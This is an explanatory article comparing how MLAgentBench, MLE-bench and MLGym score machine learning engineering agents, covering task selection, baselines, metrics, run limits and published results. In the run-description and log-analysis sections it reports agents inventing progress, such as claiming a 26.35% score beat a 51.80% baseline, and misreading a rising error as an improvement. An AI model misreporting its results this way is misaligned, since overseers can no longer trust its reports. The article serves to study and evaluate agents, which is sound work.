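# Benchmarks for machine learning engineering agents: how MLAgentBench, MLE-bench and MLGym score them, and what the scores leave out

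## What a machine learning engineering benchmark measures

Machine learning engineering is the work of training a model on a dataset to meet a given goal. A benchmark for it is a fixed set of such jobs, with rules for doing them and a formula for scoring each result. Since 2023 several research groups have built such benchmarks for AI agents, which are language models equipped to write code, train other models with it, read the results and try again. Three of these benchmarks are MLAgentBench, from Stanford University, MLE-bench, from OpenAI, and MLGym, from Meta and four universities. Their jobs look similar, but the benchmarks differ most in whether they compare an agent's result with the code it started from, with the people who once competed on the same problem, or with other agents.

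### Data, metrics and baselines

*Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example task from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. The task is to predict whether a Reddit comment breaks a given rule, such as a ban on advertising. Competitors receive 2,029 comments labelled with the right answer. They must then estimate the probability that each comment in a second set breaks the rule, and the organisers keep the labels for that set secret.

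The labelled comments are the training data. A program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers roughly agree with the labels. The comments with hidden labels are the test data. The final score comes from these, since a model is useful only if it works on new cases. To check their progress before submitting, engineers keep some of the labelled comments out of training and use them as validation data.

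In the Reddit competition, the test set contains rules that never appear in the training data, so validating a model on a random sample of training comments would probably overestimate its score on the test set. Jin and colleagues reproduce a solution written by an AI agent. It sets aside all the comments about one rule, trains on the rest, scores the model on that rule, and repeats this for each rule. Then it retrains on all the data and makes its predictions for the test comments.

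The metric is the formula that turns predictions into a score. The simplest is accuracy, the share of right answers. The Reddit competition uses AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen rule-breaking comment above a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Other tasks use the average error in a predicted house price, or the number of seconds a program takes to finish. Jin and colleagues point out that this differs from an ordinary programming exercise, where code passes its tests or fails them. The quality of a machine learning solution is instead a number on unseen data. The engineer can only estimate that number by running the training code, which may take a long time, and can only improve it by revising the code and running it again.

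A model overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training examples that do not hold elsewhere. It then usually scores much higher on the training data than on the validation data. Engineers can also overfit to the validation data by trying many variants of a model and keeping the one that scores best. Suppose someone tests 100 variants on 1,000 validation images, and every variant has a true accuracy of 64%. Chance alone would typically move each measured accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points (the standard error, √(0.64 × 0.36 / 1,000)). If these errors were independent across variants, the best of the 100 would show an accuracy of about 68%, but it would be no better than the others and would score about 64% on new images.

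During a competition, Kaggle shows competitors their scores on a "public" leaderboard and may keep a second, "private" one. In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) found that submissions sometimes overfit to the public leaderboard, so they used the private one to compare agents with humans.

A baseline is the simple solution that an engineer or agent has to beat, and it can be very weak. *MLGym* (Nathani, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) supplies a baseline that gets 49.71% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, where blind guessing gets 10%. For a task on the sentiment of film reviews, *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023) provided code that did not run as given, and used random guessing, at 50%, as the baseline. An improvement "over the baseline" can therefore be large or very small, depending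 on who wrote the baseline and how much effort they put into it.

### What an agent does in a run

A language model by itself only produces text. To do engineering, it needs a surrounding program, called the scaffold or harness, that shows it the task, offers it a list of actions (open a file, edit it, run a script), carries out the action it picks and feeds the output back. The agent is the model and the scaffold together. A change to either can change the score, so Nathani and colleagues compare model-scaffold pairs. A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task.

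In an invented example, the task is to recognise which of ten tree species a photographed leaf comes from, and the metric is accuracy. The agent finds a folder with 10,000 labelled photographs, 2,000 more without labels, and a short training script. It reads the task description and the script, then edits the script to hold out 2,000 of the labelled photographs for validation. It runs the script and gets a baseline of 54% accuracy on the training photographs and 53% on the validation photographs.

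The two figures are low and close together, which suggests that the model is too small to learn much. So the agent enlarges it and trains for longer. Now the output shows 98% on the training photographs and 60% on the validation ones, so the model is overfitting. The agent adds a step that flips and crops the photographs at random, so that the model never trains on quite the same picture twice, and gets 81% and 68%. Its next edit crashes the script. The agent reads the error message, fails twice to fix the fault, and goes back to the previous version. It submits a file of that model's predictions for the 2,000 unlabelled photographs. The benchmark's grading program, which has the labels, marks 66% of the predictions correct.

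Real runs are similar but messier. Huang and colleagues published one from 2023, in which an agent built on the language model Claude v1 worked on CIFAR-10. The starting script reached 52.53% accuracy. The agent raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training, and accuracy fell sharply. It then tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the model during training to curb overfitting, and got 49.34%. Finally, it enlarged the model, reached 64.31% and submitted.

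Other runs on the same task show why the grader has to score the submission and ignore the agent's own account of it. In one, the agent claimed that an accuracy of 26.35% improved on the baseline by 10%, even though the baseline was listed directly above as 51.80%. Huang and colleagues found similar made-up progress in about 20% of the Claude v1 runs on CIFAR-10. In another 40%, the agent planned an edit that was too complex and got stuck debugging it.

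### Who built the three benchmarks, and why

The Stanford group released the first version of MLAgentBench in October 2023, with 15 tasks, and the final version at a machine learning conference in July 2024, with 13. In the final version, Huang, Vora and colleagues (2024) asked whether agents driven by powerful language models could "perform machine learning experimentation effectively". Their larger ambition, described at the start of the 2023 paper, was an AI research agent that forms hypotheses and tests them as a scientist would. The group chose machine learning because its experiments are fairly quick, run entirely on a computer and produce a clear number. Their best agent in 2024 succeeded in 37.5% of runs on average, with success measured by improvement over the starting code.

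OpenAI published MLE-bench on 10 October 2024. Chan and colleagues built it from 75 past Kaggle competitions, partly because the old leaderboards allow a comparison with people. They said they built it to understand the risk that automated engineers would speed up AI research. They saw benefits in this, such as faster work on healthcare, climate science and AI safety, but they worried that agents able to improve their own training code could advance the strongest models much faster than human researchers do, and faster than anyone could understand or secure the results. Several AI companies have written similar concerns into their safety policies, and Chan and colleagues propose MLE-bench as one way to measure the risk. The best agent at the time, OpenAI's o1-preview model in a scaffold called AIDE, did well enough for a Kaggle medal in 16.9% of attempts.

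MLGym followed in February 2025. Nathani and colleagues, from Meta and four universities, designed it to train agents as well as test them. The name refers to the "gym" format of reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. MLGym's 13 tasks include more than prediction. In some, the agent writes a strategy for a repeated game such as the prisoner's dilemma, and in others it trains a model to play an arcade game or get through a maze.

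The MLGym paper ranks research ability on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5. Level 0 is reproducing an existing paper, Level 1 is improving on a baseline that is not the best known result, Level 2 is matching the best known result without having seen it, and Level 5 is carrying out a research programme that lasts months or years. Nathani and colleagues place MLGym at Level 1. The models they tested improved on the baselines, usually by finding better hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that the engineer fixes before training), but came up with no new algorithms.

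| Benchmark | Year | Tasks | Starting code supplied? | What the agent hands in | What a score is compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLAgentBench | 2023; final version 2024 | 15, then 13 | Yes, though in a few tasks it does not run as given | Mostly a file of predictions; sometimes a saved model or faster code | The starting code |
| MLE-bench | 2024 | 75 | No | A file of predictions | Human teams on Kaggle |
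| MLGym | 2025 | 13 | Yes | Predictions, trained models or program code, depending on the task | The best agent in the comparison |

All three groups were interested in how much of AI research a machine could take over, and they measured a part of it that is easy to grade. Huang and colleagues wrote about automating the engineering part of research. Chan and colleagues conceded that Kaggle problems come with clean data and a clear metric, whereas in real research working out the data and the metric is often a large part of the problem. They also wrote that a model able to solve a large fraction of MLE-bench could probably carry out many open-ended machine learning tasks. This is a guess about how well success on easily graded tasks predicts success on the rest of research, and it is still disputed. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, concluded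 from early evidence on a different test that it cannot yet do so.

The early scores do not describe current agents. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, November 2026) reported medals in 70.7% of attempts on the full MLE-bench within the usual 24 hours per competition, and in 76.0% within 48 hours. *MLE Agents* (Raj, November 2026) described agents that did this kind of work on industrial search-ranking models under engineers' supervision. Their best model raised search volume by 0.23% in a large live trial.

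### The same score against three yardsticks

The invented leaf classifier got 66% on its test. Whether that is good depends on what one sets beside it.

If the starting script gets 52% on the same test, the agent has improved on it by 27% in relative terms, which MLAgentBench would count as a clear success. Now suppose that 1,200 human teams once competed on this dataset, and that the team in 120th place, the last to earn a bronze medal, got 91%. Under MLE-bench's rule, the agent earns no medal, and it would not have earned one with 85% either. If the agent is compared with four others that scored between 55% and 63%, it is the best of the group, and MLGym would score the others relative to it. If a sixth agent then scores 90%, the first one falls well behind, although its model still classifies exactly the same leaves correctly.

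A 40% success rate in MLAgentBench is hardly comparable to a 40% medal rate in MLE-bench, and neither converts into an MLGym score. The scoring method can also determine whether a benchmark shows any difference between agents. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored the released runs of eight agent benchmarks in other ways. In ALE-Bench, contest scores separated the ten best agents, but all ten tied when Hu graded them against the median human. They tied even though nearly half of the runs had beaten that human, because this kind of threshold gives no credit for how far a run exceeds it.

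## Tasks, starting materials and the rules of a run

A score also depends on which tasks the benchmark's builders choose, how they prepare the files, how long they let a run last and how much they let the agent find out about its score during the run. The three benchmarks differ on all of these points, even where they use the same dataset.

### Where the tasks come from

Huang and colleagues picked the 15 tasks in the 2023 version of MLAgentBench by hand. They wanted tasks that varied in difficulty and age, with experiments that were quick and cheap to run.

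| Category | Tasks | What the agent hands in |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical tasks | Classify CIFAR-10 photographs; judge the sentiment of film reviews; sort scientific papers by subject using their citations | A file of predictions |
| Classic Kaggle | Predict house prices; classify the passengers of a fictional spaceship | A file of predictions |
| Kaggle challenges | Predict the progress of Parkinson's disease; recognise sea animals; score pupils' essays; find aircraft contrails in satellite images | A file of predictions |
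| Current research | Train a model to imitate classic algorithms (CLRS); train a language model on about 10 million words (BabyLM) | A saved model |
| Improve code | Make the language model Llama 7B generate text faster; speed up an image model written with slow loops | The code, which the benchmark times |
| LLM tools | Write a program that reviews literature; write one that produces bibliography entries | The program, which people assess |

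MLAgentBench includes four Kaggle challenges that had opened only two to ten months earlier, so that some tasks could not have been in the language models' training data.

The two tool-writing tasks had no numerical score, so the group left them out of its charts. No run completed either task. The final version, which Huang and colleagues published in 2024, has 13 tasks, the number that remains without these two.

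Later users have cut the list further. Gandhi, Patwardhan and colleagues (2024), in *BudgetMLAgent*, also left out the sea-animal and contrail tasks because their computers could not handle such large datasets. Their average over "all the tasks of MLAgentBench" covers only 11 tasks.

For MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues began with the 5,673 finished competitions in a public catalogue of Kaggle's data. Removing the "community" competitions, whose quality is checked less rigorously, left 586. They screened those by hand and kept 75, plus seven more on which developers can practise without using the test tasks. At least two machine learning engineers from leading AI companies checked each competition in the final set.

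The engineers who screened Kaggle competitions for MLE-bench applied nine criteria. A competition had to call for skills that matter in present-day machine learning, and its description had to be complete enough to work from, with no crucial detail found only in the discussion forum. The competition had to have ended, and its dataset could not be in wide use outside Kaggle. The other five criteria concern whether someone else can rerun the competition offline: a metric that a local program can compute, training and test data from the same distribution, a CSV file of answers as the final output, no downloads from other websites, and a licence that allows reuse.

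The 75 competitions that remained cover 15 types of problem, and their organisers had offered $1,948,016 in prizes. Chan and colleagues sorted them by complexity, based on their estimate of how long an experienced engineer today would need to produce "a sensible solution", excluding the time taken to train models. Less than two hours counts as low complexity, two to ten hours as medium, and more than ten as high.

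| Complexity | Estimated engineer time | Competitions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Under 2 hours | 22 | Spot cacti in aerial photographs; identify dog breeds |
| Medium | 2 to 10 hours | 38 | Outline structures in kidney tissue; predict pressure in a ventilator |
| High | Over 10 hours | 15 | Predict how mRNA vaccines degrade; find ink in scans of ancient scrolls |

Producing a sensible solution is easier than winning a medal. The labels reflect the work needed to get a reasonable model running, and they are a poor guide to how strong the human competition was.

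MLGym's 13 tasks come mostly from standard teaching and research datasets. Nathani and colleagues chose them to cover different areas of machine learning, and describe no screening process like MLE-bench's. Five are ordinary prediction tasks with labelled data: predicting house prices, classifying images from CIFAR-10, classifying clothing pictures from Fashion-MNIST, captioning photographs, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In another task, the agent trains a language model to predict the next word or word fragment in web text.

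In three more tasks, the agent uses reinforcement learning to train a model that steers through a maze, drives an underpowered car up a hill, or plays the arcade game Breakout. For the last four, the agent submits code. Three are repeated games: the prisoner's dilemma; the "battle of the sexes", in which two players want to meet but prefer different places; and Colonel Blotto, in which two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields. The fourth is 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver has to find true or false values for a set of variables that satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three of the variables.

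Nathani and colleagues say they included the games to show what the framework can do, not to test game theory rigorously. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) nevertheless reports results for agents on the same 13 tasks, and on tasks from MLAgentBench.

### What the agent receives

In MLAgentBench, the agent starts with a folder and a task description. The description gives the goal, the metric and the format of the answer. It may also set constraints, such as a maximum model size or number of passes through the training data, and occasionally specifies part of the method. For the film-review task, for example, the instructions are to fine-tune BERT, an older language model, by training it a little further on the reviews. The folder holds labelled training data, unlabelled test data, notes on both, and some starting code. According to Huang and colleagues' repository, a second folder, hidden from the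 agent, holds the evaluation program.

MLE-bench supplies no starting code, so the agent has to write the whole solution. It gets the text of the competition's "Overview" and "Data" pages, the data itself, and a computer with common machine learning packages installed. An MLAgentBench agent that fails to improve the script it was given for CIFAR-10 can still run that script and submit baseline predictions, but an MLE-bench agent whose code never works has nothing to submit.

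MLAgentBench and MLE-bench also set different goals. On CIFAR-10, MLAgentBench agents had to improve the starting model by more than 10%. In the run that Huang and colleagues published, the agent wrote in its plan that it would save its predictions once it reached that target, and it did. MLE-bench's standing instructions tell the agent to get the best score it can, so it has no natural stopping point.

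MLGym supplies starting code, and the quality of that code varies a lot from task to task. The house-price task starts with ridge regression, one of the simplest prediction methods. The 3-SAT task starts with a rule that picks the next variable at random. The language-modelling task starts with version 8 of a public project whose contributors had already tuned the code to train quickly. Improving on any of these counts as beating the baseline, although the random rule is much easier to improve on than the tuned code.

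### Rebuilt test sets

Kaggle often keeps the test labels secret after a competition ends. Without them Chan and colleagues could not grade new submissions, so for most competitions they made a new test set from the public training data. They usually moved 10% of the labelled examples into it and hid their labels. The agent trains on the rest.

For many competitions, it made no sense to hold out 10% of the training data as a new test set. The New York taxi fare competition had about 55.4 million training examples and a test set of only 9,914. Ten per cent would have been 5.5 million rides, so Chan and colleagues held out 9,914 to match the original test set. The ancient scrolls competition had only three training samples, so they moved one into the test set and left two for the agent to learn from. In the kidney tissue competition, they moved three of the eight training samples.

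Some data could not be divided at random. In a competition on lung disease, several records may belong to one patient. A model could do well by recognising patients whose records appeared in both the training and test data, so Chan and colleagues kept each patient's records together. For a fashion retailer's sales, they used the final seven days as the test set, because the original task was to predict the following week. In a few competitions, including one on insulting comments, the organisers had published the test labels, so Chan and colleagues could keep the original test set.

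To check the new test sets, Chan and colleagues confirmed that Kaggle's sample submission, which shows the required format, scored about the same on them as on the old ones. But MLE-bench ranks agents against human competitors who were tested on different examples and often had more training data.

### Actions, steps and hours

| | MLAgentBench (2023) | MLE-bench | MLGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on one run | 50 actions with Claude v1, 30 with GPT-4 | 24 hours | 50 steps, plus a time limit on training commands |
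| Ways to act | A fixed list of file and code actions | Whatever the scaffold offers | Any non-interactive shell command, plus file tools |
| Runs per task in the original experiments | 25 with Claude v1, 8 with GPT-4 | Usually 3 | 4 |

MLAgentBench's basic actions let an agent list, read, write, copy and edit files, undo an edit, run any Python script, and declare a final answer. Some larger actions make a separate call to a language model. "Understand File" has the model summarize a long file. "Edit Script" has it rewrite a file from a short instruction, such as "add dropout after each layer". "Reflection" has it review the agent's research log and comment on a question.

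MLGym agents type commands into a Linux shell, one per step. They can run almost anything except interactive programs such as the text editor vim, and they have extra commands for searching, viewing and editing files. Nathani and colleagues also built a tool for finding research papers and a memory where an agent can store its best settings, but the agents in their main experiments had neither. Those agents saw only their five most recent commands and their output, so an agent at step 40 could not see what it had tried at step 10 unless it had saved a note in a file.

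Fifty actions in MLAgentBench can cover more work than 50 steps in MLGym, because one "Edit Script" action can do the work of several MLGym steps, such as opening a file, scrolling to the right place and replacing lines. Within MLAgentBench, GPT-4 got 30 actions and Claude v1 got 50, solely because GPT-4 was expensive. Gandhi and colleagues later put GPT-4's cost at roughly $0.52 to $2.90 per run. GPT-4 still did best on almost all tasks, so the lower limit probably made its lead look smaller than it was.

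A step limit restricts how many decisions an agent makes but not how long each one takes to carry out, so on its own it would reward an agent for training an enormous model in a single step. Nathani and colleagues therefore gave each MLGym task its own time limit for training commands, partly to stop agents from simply adding parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). When an agent uses up its 50 steps, the benchmark submits its work as it stands, even if the agent was halfway through an edit.

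Under a limit on hours, an MLE-bench agent can try as many ideas as it likes, but it has to consider how long each one takes. Human competitors often had weeks or months. Chan and colleagues told the agents how much time they had in total and kept reminding them how much was left. Two of the three scaffolds they tested still tended to stop early, sometimes after a few minutes. The third, AIDE, kept prompting the model to improve its solution until the time ran out.

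The standard machine for MLE-bench has a single Nvidia A10, a graphics chip with 24 gigabytes of memory, along with 36 virtual processor cores and 440 gigabytes of main memory. Developers can use other hardware and run their agents for more or less than the standard 24 hours, because the benchmark accepts any method that produces a valid file. Chan and colleagues ask developers to report their hardware and running time, whether the agent had internet access, and whether its prompts contained parts of known solutions. Two MLE-bench scores can therefore come from quite different conditions. For instance, Chen and colleagues' agent scored higher with 48 hours than with 24.

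One attempt at all 75 MLE-bench competitions takes 1,800 GPU-hours. Chan and colleagues recommend that anyone without that much computing time run only the 22 low-complexity competitions, known as MLE-bench Lite. They put the storage needed for these at 158 gigabytes, compared with 3.3 terabytes for the full set.

### What the agent hands in

An MLE-bench run must end with a single CSV file in a specified folder. MLE-bench's standing instructions require this even though some of the original competitions asked for something else, such as a program that Kaggle would run itself. A trained model has to produce the predictions, so the agent may not look at the test examples and fill in the answers itself.

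Nathani and colleagues argue that a table of predictions cannot work for every kind of machine learning. Their maze task, for example, has no list of right answers. The agent submits several models, each trained from a different random starting point, and the evaluation program runs them through a series of mazes and averages their rewards. One lucky training run is therefore less likely to decide the result.

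In the 3-SAT task, the agent receives a working solver that sets one variable at a time and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. The solver file is read-only, and the agent writes only the rule that chooses which variable to set next. The score is the time the solver needs for 100 puzzles. A good rule helps the solver reach contradictions early and skip large parts of the search, but a rule that is slow to compute can take more time than it saves.

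For the games, the agent submits a function that takes the moves played so far and returns the next move. In the prisoner's dilemma, the function plays 20 rounds against a fixed opponent program. In each round, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does in that round, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect.

The agent can read the opponent's code, a simple program that sometimes moves at random and sometimes reacts to the previous round. The agent should always defect against the random moves, since its choices cannot influence them. Cooperation can only help if it makes the reacting part of the program more likely to cooperate in the next round. An agent that reads the code carefully could work out a good strategy with simple probability calculations before playing. Nathani and colleagues acknowledge that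 these tasks measure how well an agent understands and exploits a known program. They plan versions with hidden opponents, in which each strategy meets several others in a tournament.

### What an agent learns about its score

The invented leaf-recognition agent scored 68% on its own validation photographs and 66% on the hidden test. It had seen only the validation score before submitting. Whether a real agent would also see its test score before submitting depends on the benchmark.

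An MLE-bench agent doesn't see its score during a run. It can send its submission file to a small server as often as it likes, but the server only reports whether the file is valid and, if not, what is wrong with it, such as a missing column. Human competitors get more feedback, since Kaggle often lets them submit up to five times a day and shows them a public leaderboard score each time. The agent has to hold back some labelled data to measure its own progress and decide which solution to trust.

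Chan and colleagues found that agents did not always call the validation server, one of the few aids they had, although their prompts encouraged it. In 2024, even o1-preview ended about one attempt in six without a valid submission file.

In MLGym the agent would know the 66%, because the command "validate" runs the evaluation program on its current solution and returns the score on the test set. The agent can use this command as often as it likes within its 50 steps, and "submit" ends the run. Nathani and colleagues write that this helps the agent "to continuously improve its performance on the test set". But an agent that keeps whichever solution does best on the test set is using that set as validation data, so it can overfit and end up with too high a score.

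The data for the language-modelling task consist of 1.773 billion training tokens (words or word fragments) and 100 million validation tokens. The task has no separate test set, and the official score is the model's performance on the validation tokens.

This matters most for the prediction tasks, where the score is supposed to estimate how the model will do on cases nobody has looked at. It matters less for the three reinforcement learning tasks and the games, where the agent is trying to do well in a known environment and experimenting in that environment is a normal part of the work.

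MLAgentBench has no command that returns a score. The agent sees what its own scripts print, and the evaluation program runs on the final contents of the folder after the run ends. Huang and colleagues say the test data come without labels, but in their published CIFAR-10 run the agent's notes list a "test accuracy" for each experiment, so the starting script apparently reported one. On that task, at least, the agent seems to have worked with a figure very close to the one used to judge its success.

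MLGym also lets agents read the evaluation program, which they cannot do in MLAgentBench. The program and locally stored datasets are read-only, and the tool blocks attempts to edit them and returns an explanation. Reading the program helps an agent get the format right and shows it exactly how its work is scored, including any gap between the score and the intended task.

### What the choice of tasks favours

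A program can compute the score for every task in the final versions of the three benchmarks. This makes grading easy and consistent, but it leaves out work whose quality a person has to judge. The tool-writing tasks in an earlier version of MLAgentBench were an attempt to include such work.

Kaggle problems already come with clean data and a clear metric, and MLE-bench narrows the field further by removing competitions with unclear descriptions or data that engineers would have to fetch from elsewhere. This makes the benchmark fairer, since an agent should not fail because of a badly written task, but it also makes the tasks less like ordinary research. Chan and colleagues themselves call for more tests that resemble the daily work of researchers who train large language models.

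The requirement that training and test data come from the same distribution has a similar effect. The Reddit competition would fit this requirement poorly, because its test comments concern rules that never appear in the training data. The data a model receives in use has often changed since training, and an engineer has to plan for that. MLE-bench keeps a little of this difficulty where Chan and colleagues split the data by patient or date.

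MLAgentBench and MLGym favour small, familiar problems. Both include CIFAR-10 and house-price prediction, whereas Chan and colleagues avoided such widely used datasets when they built MLE-bench. Engineers have published many solutions to these problems, so an agent can do well by applying a standard method. However, the two benchmarks also cover tasks that MLE-bench cannot, such as making code faster or training a model to choose actions.

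Because benchmarks are expensive to run, users tend to choose the easier tasks. Gandhi and colleagues dropped two large image datasets, and many developers run only MLE-bench Lite, which consists of the low-complexity competitions. In 2024, o1-preview with AIDE won medals in 34.3% of its attempts at those competitions, 8.8% at medium complexity and 10.0% at high. The difference between medium and high is within the statistical error, so for o1-preview the complexity labels separated the low-complexity competitions from the rest, but did not clearly separate medium from high. Its overall rate was 16.9%, about half its Lite score. Chen and colleagues' agent has since scored far above 34.3% on the full set.

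## MLAgentBench: scoring by improvement over the starting code

Huang and colleagues define MLAgentBench's success rate as the percentage of runs that end more than 10% above the baseline's average performance. For a metric where higher is better, such as accuracy, a run succeeds if

s_last > 1.10 × b

where s_last is the score of the agent's work when the run ends and b is the average score of the baseline. For an error or a running time, where lower is better, the condition is

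s_last < 0.90 × b

The success rate on a task is the number of runs that meet the condition, divided by the number of all runs.

MLAgentBench scores only the final version of the agent's folder, although it saves a copy after every action and the grader could search these for the best result. An agent fails if it reaches 64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and then overwrites its predictions with those of a model that gets 50%. That seems fair, since anyone who took over the project would inherit the final files.

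The baseline score has to be an average because the same training script gives a different result each time. Huang and colleagues obtain it with a trivial agent that runs the starting script unchanged and submits. In two of their published CIFAR-10 logs, the unchanged script got 52.53% and 51.80%. In one log, the agent also recorded 49.34% for a version with dropout, but its edit seems to create the dropout layers without connecting them to the model, so this is probably a third baseline result. If so, chance alone moved the baseline by about 6% of its value, more than half of the gain that counts as success. An agent learns what it has to beat by running the script, and a single run gives it a noisy figure. The later *FML-bench* (2025) supplies the original results in a file.

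### What 10% means

The improvement is relative, so its difficulty depends on the baseline and on how the metric expresses the result.

| Baseline | Needed for success |
|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | More than 55% |
| 92% accuracy | More than 101.2%, which is impossible |
| Error of 0.20 | Less than 0.18 |
| 8% of answers wrong | Less than 7.2% wrong |

When the metric is accuracy, an agent cannot succeed if the baseline is above about 90.9%, because a 10% relative improvement would take it past 100%. If the metric is error rate instead, an agent can succeed from a baseline of 92% accuracy by cutting the error rate from 8% to 7.2%. That means reaching only 92.8% accuracy, which may take no more than a small adjustment to the training settings.

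When the baseline is very weak, success is easier to reach if the metric is accuracy than if it is error rate. A program that guesses among ten categories gets 10% right, so 11% accuracy would count as a success. If the metric were error rate, the agent would have to lower it from 90% to 81%, which means 19% accuracy. The two metrics require the same accuracy only when the baseline is at 50%.

The agent also has to know whether a higher or lower score is better. While developing the benchmark, Huang and colleagues saw an agent on the Parkinson's task raise its score from 61.40 to 76.16 and record this as an improvement. The score was SMAPE, a percentage error, so the model's error had risen by about 24%. The researchers concluded that a task description must state clearly which file and which metric the grader will use.

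### Tasks without a working baseline

The code for four tasks (house prices, spaceship passengers, film reviews and sea animals) does not run as supplied. For these, Huang and colleagues used random predictions as the baseline. Guessing gets 50% accuracy on the film reviews, so an agent needs just over 55%. For house prices, random guesses are so inaccurate that almost any fitted model should cut the error by 10%.

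Even so, agents often failed, and all those built on Claude v1 had success rates close to zero on the film review and sea animal tasks. For the film reviews, an agent had no predictions to grade until it had written a working program. On tasks like this, the success rate mostly measures whether an agent can produce working code rather than how good the resulting model is.

### Average improvement

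The second measure is average improvement, the mean of (s_last − b) / b, with the sign reversed when the score is an error or a running time. It covers only runs that end with a valid submission. Suppose one agent improves on the baseline by 40% in two of ten attempts and produces no valid submission in the other eight, while another agent improves on it by 20% in all ten. The first agent's average improvement is twice the second's, but its success rate is 20% and the second's is 100%. Huang and colleagues published both measures, and average improvement is misleading without the success rate.

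The wording of the tasks also affects this measure. A CIFAR-10 agent that stops once it reaches the 10% target has followed its instructions, but its average improvement understates what it could have achieved. A few tasks can also dominate an average across tasks, because gains are much easier to make on some than on others. In *DeltaML-Bench* (2026), which also scores gains over a baseline, the five highest-scoring tasks out of 48 accounted for between 58.0% and 97.8% of each agent's total positive improvement.

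### Results in 2023 and 2024

In 2023 Huang and colleagues ran their agent 25 times per task with Claude v1 and 8 times with GPT-4. The GPT-4 agent succeeded in almost 90% of its runs on sorting scientific papers by subject, with an average improvement of 48.18%. On the recent Kaggle challenges and BabyLM, its success rate ranged from 0 to 30%. With eight runs per task, each run changes the success rate by 12.5 percentage points, and a rate of 0 is weak evidence that the agent can never succeed. An agent with a true success rate of 31% would fail all eight runs about 5% of the time.

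MLAgentBench also tested AutoGPT and LangChain, two popular general-purpose scaffolds, with Claude v1. The paper's own scaffold did much better on five tasks, including CIFAR-10 and house prices. On the others, all the Claude v1 agents scored so close to zero that the comparison showed little.

Huang and colleagues were surprised to find that their agent sometimes did better without its research log. The log was a file with a summary of every step, from which the agent could retrieve whatever seemed relevant. Without it, the agent saw only its most recent steps. The version without the log did better on the three canonical tasks (CIFAR-10, film reviews and scientific papers), and on CIFAR-10, Claude v1 without a log could even beat GPT-4 with one. They suggest that a long history distracts the agent when simple local changes are enough, and they noticed that agents with the log tended to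 try bigger changes and get stuck debugging them. On harder tasks the log generally seemed to help.

The 2024 version compared seven language models. Claude 3 Opus came first with an average success rate of 37.5%. Success rates ranged from 100% on well-established older datasets to 0% on recent Kaggle challenges. The models had probably seen many solutions to the older problems, but the recent challenges were also harder, so we can't tell from the gap how much of the success came from familiarity. Chan and colleagues reported that the MLAgentBench scaffold, running GPT-4o, earned medals in only 0.8% of its attempts at MLE-bench.

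### Later results on the same tasks

Newer models have done much better on some of these tasks. Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *ML-Agent*, tested several on three MLAgentBench tasks and measured the average gain over the starting script across eight runs. The figures after the ± sign show the spread.

| Scaffold and model | CIFAR-10 | House prices | Pupils' essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLAgentBench scaffold, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.8% ± 29.1 | 1.2% ± 2.1 | 0.1% ± 0.0 |
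| MLAgentBench scaffold, DeepSeek-R1 | 29.0% ± 23.6 | 3.5% ± 2.2 | 5.5% ± 5.1 |
| MLAgentBench scaffold, GPT-5 | 61.5% ± 36.2 | 12.2% ± 4.1 | 12.7% ± 4.1 |
| AIDE, GPT-5 | 76.5% ± 8.1 | 22.2% ± 4.7 | 8.8% ± 9.4 |
| ML-Agent (7-billion-parameter model) | 33.8% ± 11.3 | 6.8% ± 3.5 | 13.5% ± 2.4 |

If the CIFAR-10 script still got about 52% accuracy, a gain of 61.5% would mean an accuracy of about 84%, and a gain of 76.5% would mean about 92%. A perfect classifier would show a gain of about 92%, so the best agent had little room left to improve. With the MLAgentBench scaffold, GPT-5's average gain was above 10% on all three tasks. But with a spread of 4 points around an average of 12%, some runs on house prices and essays probably fell short of the 10% needed to count as a success.

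These gains are not directly comparable with those from 2023. Liu and colleagues gave agents a working script for every task, including house prices, where the original script had not run. They also limited runs to 15 steps and 30 minutes, and rewrote some instructions. In one, they told the agent to try its best to raise test accuracy to 99.99%, so it had no reason to stop at a 10% improvement. The small ML-Agent model had also trained on these three tasks, so its results here are weak evidence of how it would handle a new one.

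*ML-AutoResearch* reports results for small open models before and after training on examples of successful research runs. On MLAgentBench, Qwen3-14B's average normalised score over three evaluation seeds rose from 0.126 to 0.420. The 8-billion-parameter version went from 0.044 to 0.215, and the 4-billion one from zero to 0.101. The scores varied a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.193 for the trained 14-billion model, but the increase at all three sizes suggests that the training helped.

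These results don't give a current success rate on all 13 tasks. Liu and colleagues used a version of GPT-5 from August 2025, and the 37.5% dates from early 2024. Medal rates on MLE-bench have risen so much since 2024 that a current agent would very likely score far higher.

### Reading the logs

Huang and colleagues found that studying how an agent worked was more useful for improving it than a single score. They considered having GPT-3.5 sort the logs automatically, but it was too unreliable, so people read the CIFAR-10 logs and put most of the runs into five categories:

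- Hallucination: the agent claims to know something it has not checked, or makes up a result.
- Debugging: it cannot repair its own edit, usually because of wrong indentation, variable names or array shapes.
- Token length: the prompt grows too long for the language model.
- Bad plan: the agent's approach brings no direct progress, for example because it drops part of the data before finding out whether that part is useful.
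- Success: the agent completes the task, knows that it has, and submits.

Invented results and failed debugging accounted for about 60% of the Claude v1 runs. GPT-4 avoided both problems but failed more often because of bad plans. Most bad plans came in the first few steps, and agents rarely recovered from them. Better editing tools might help an agent that cannot debug, but would do little for one that starts with a bad plan.

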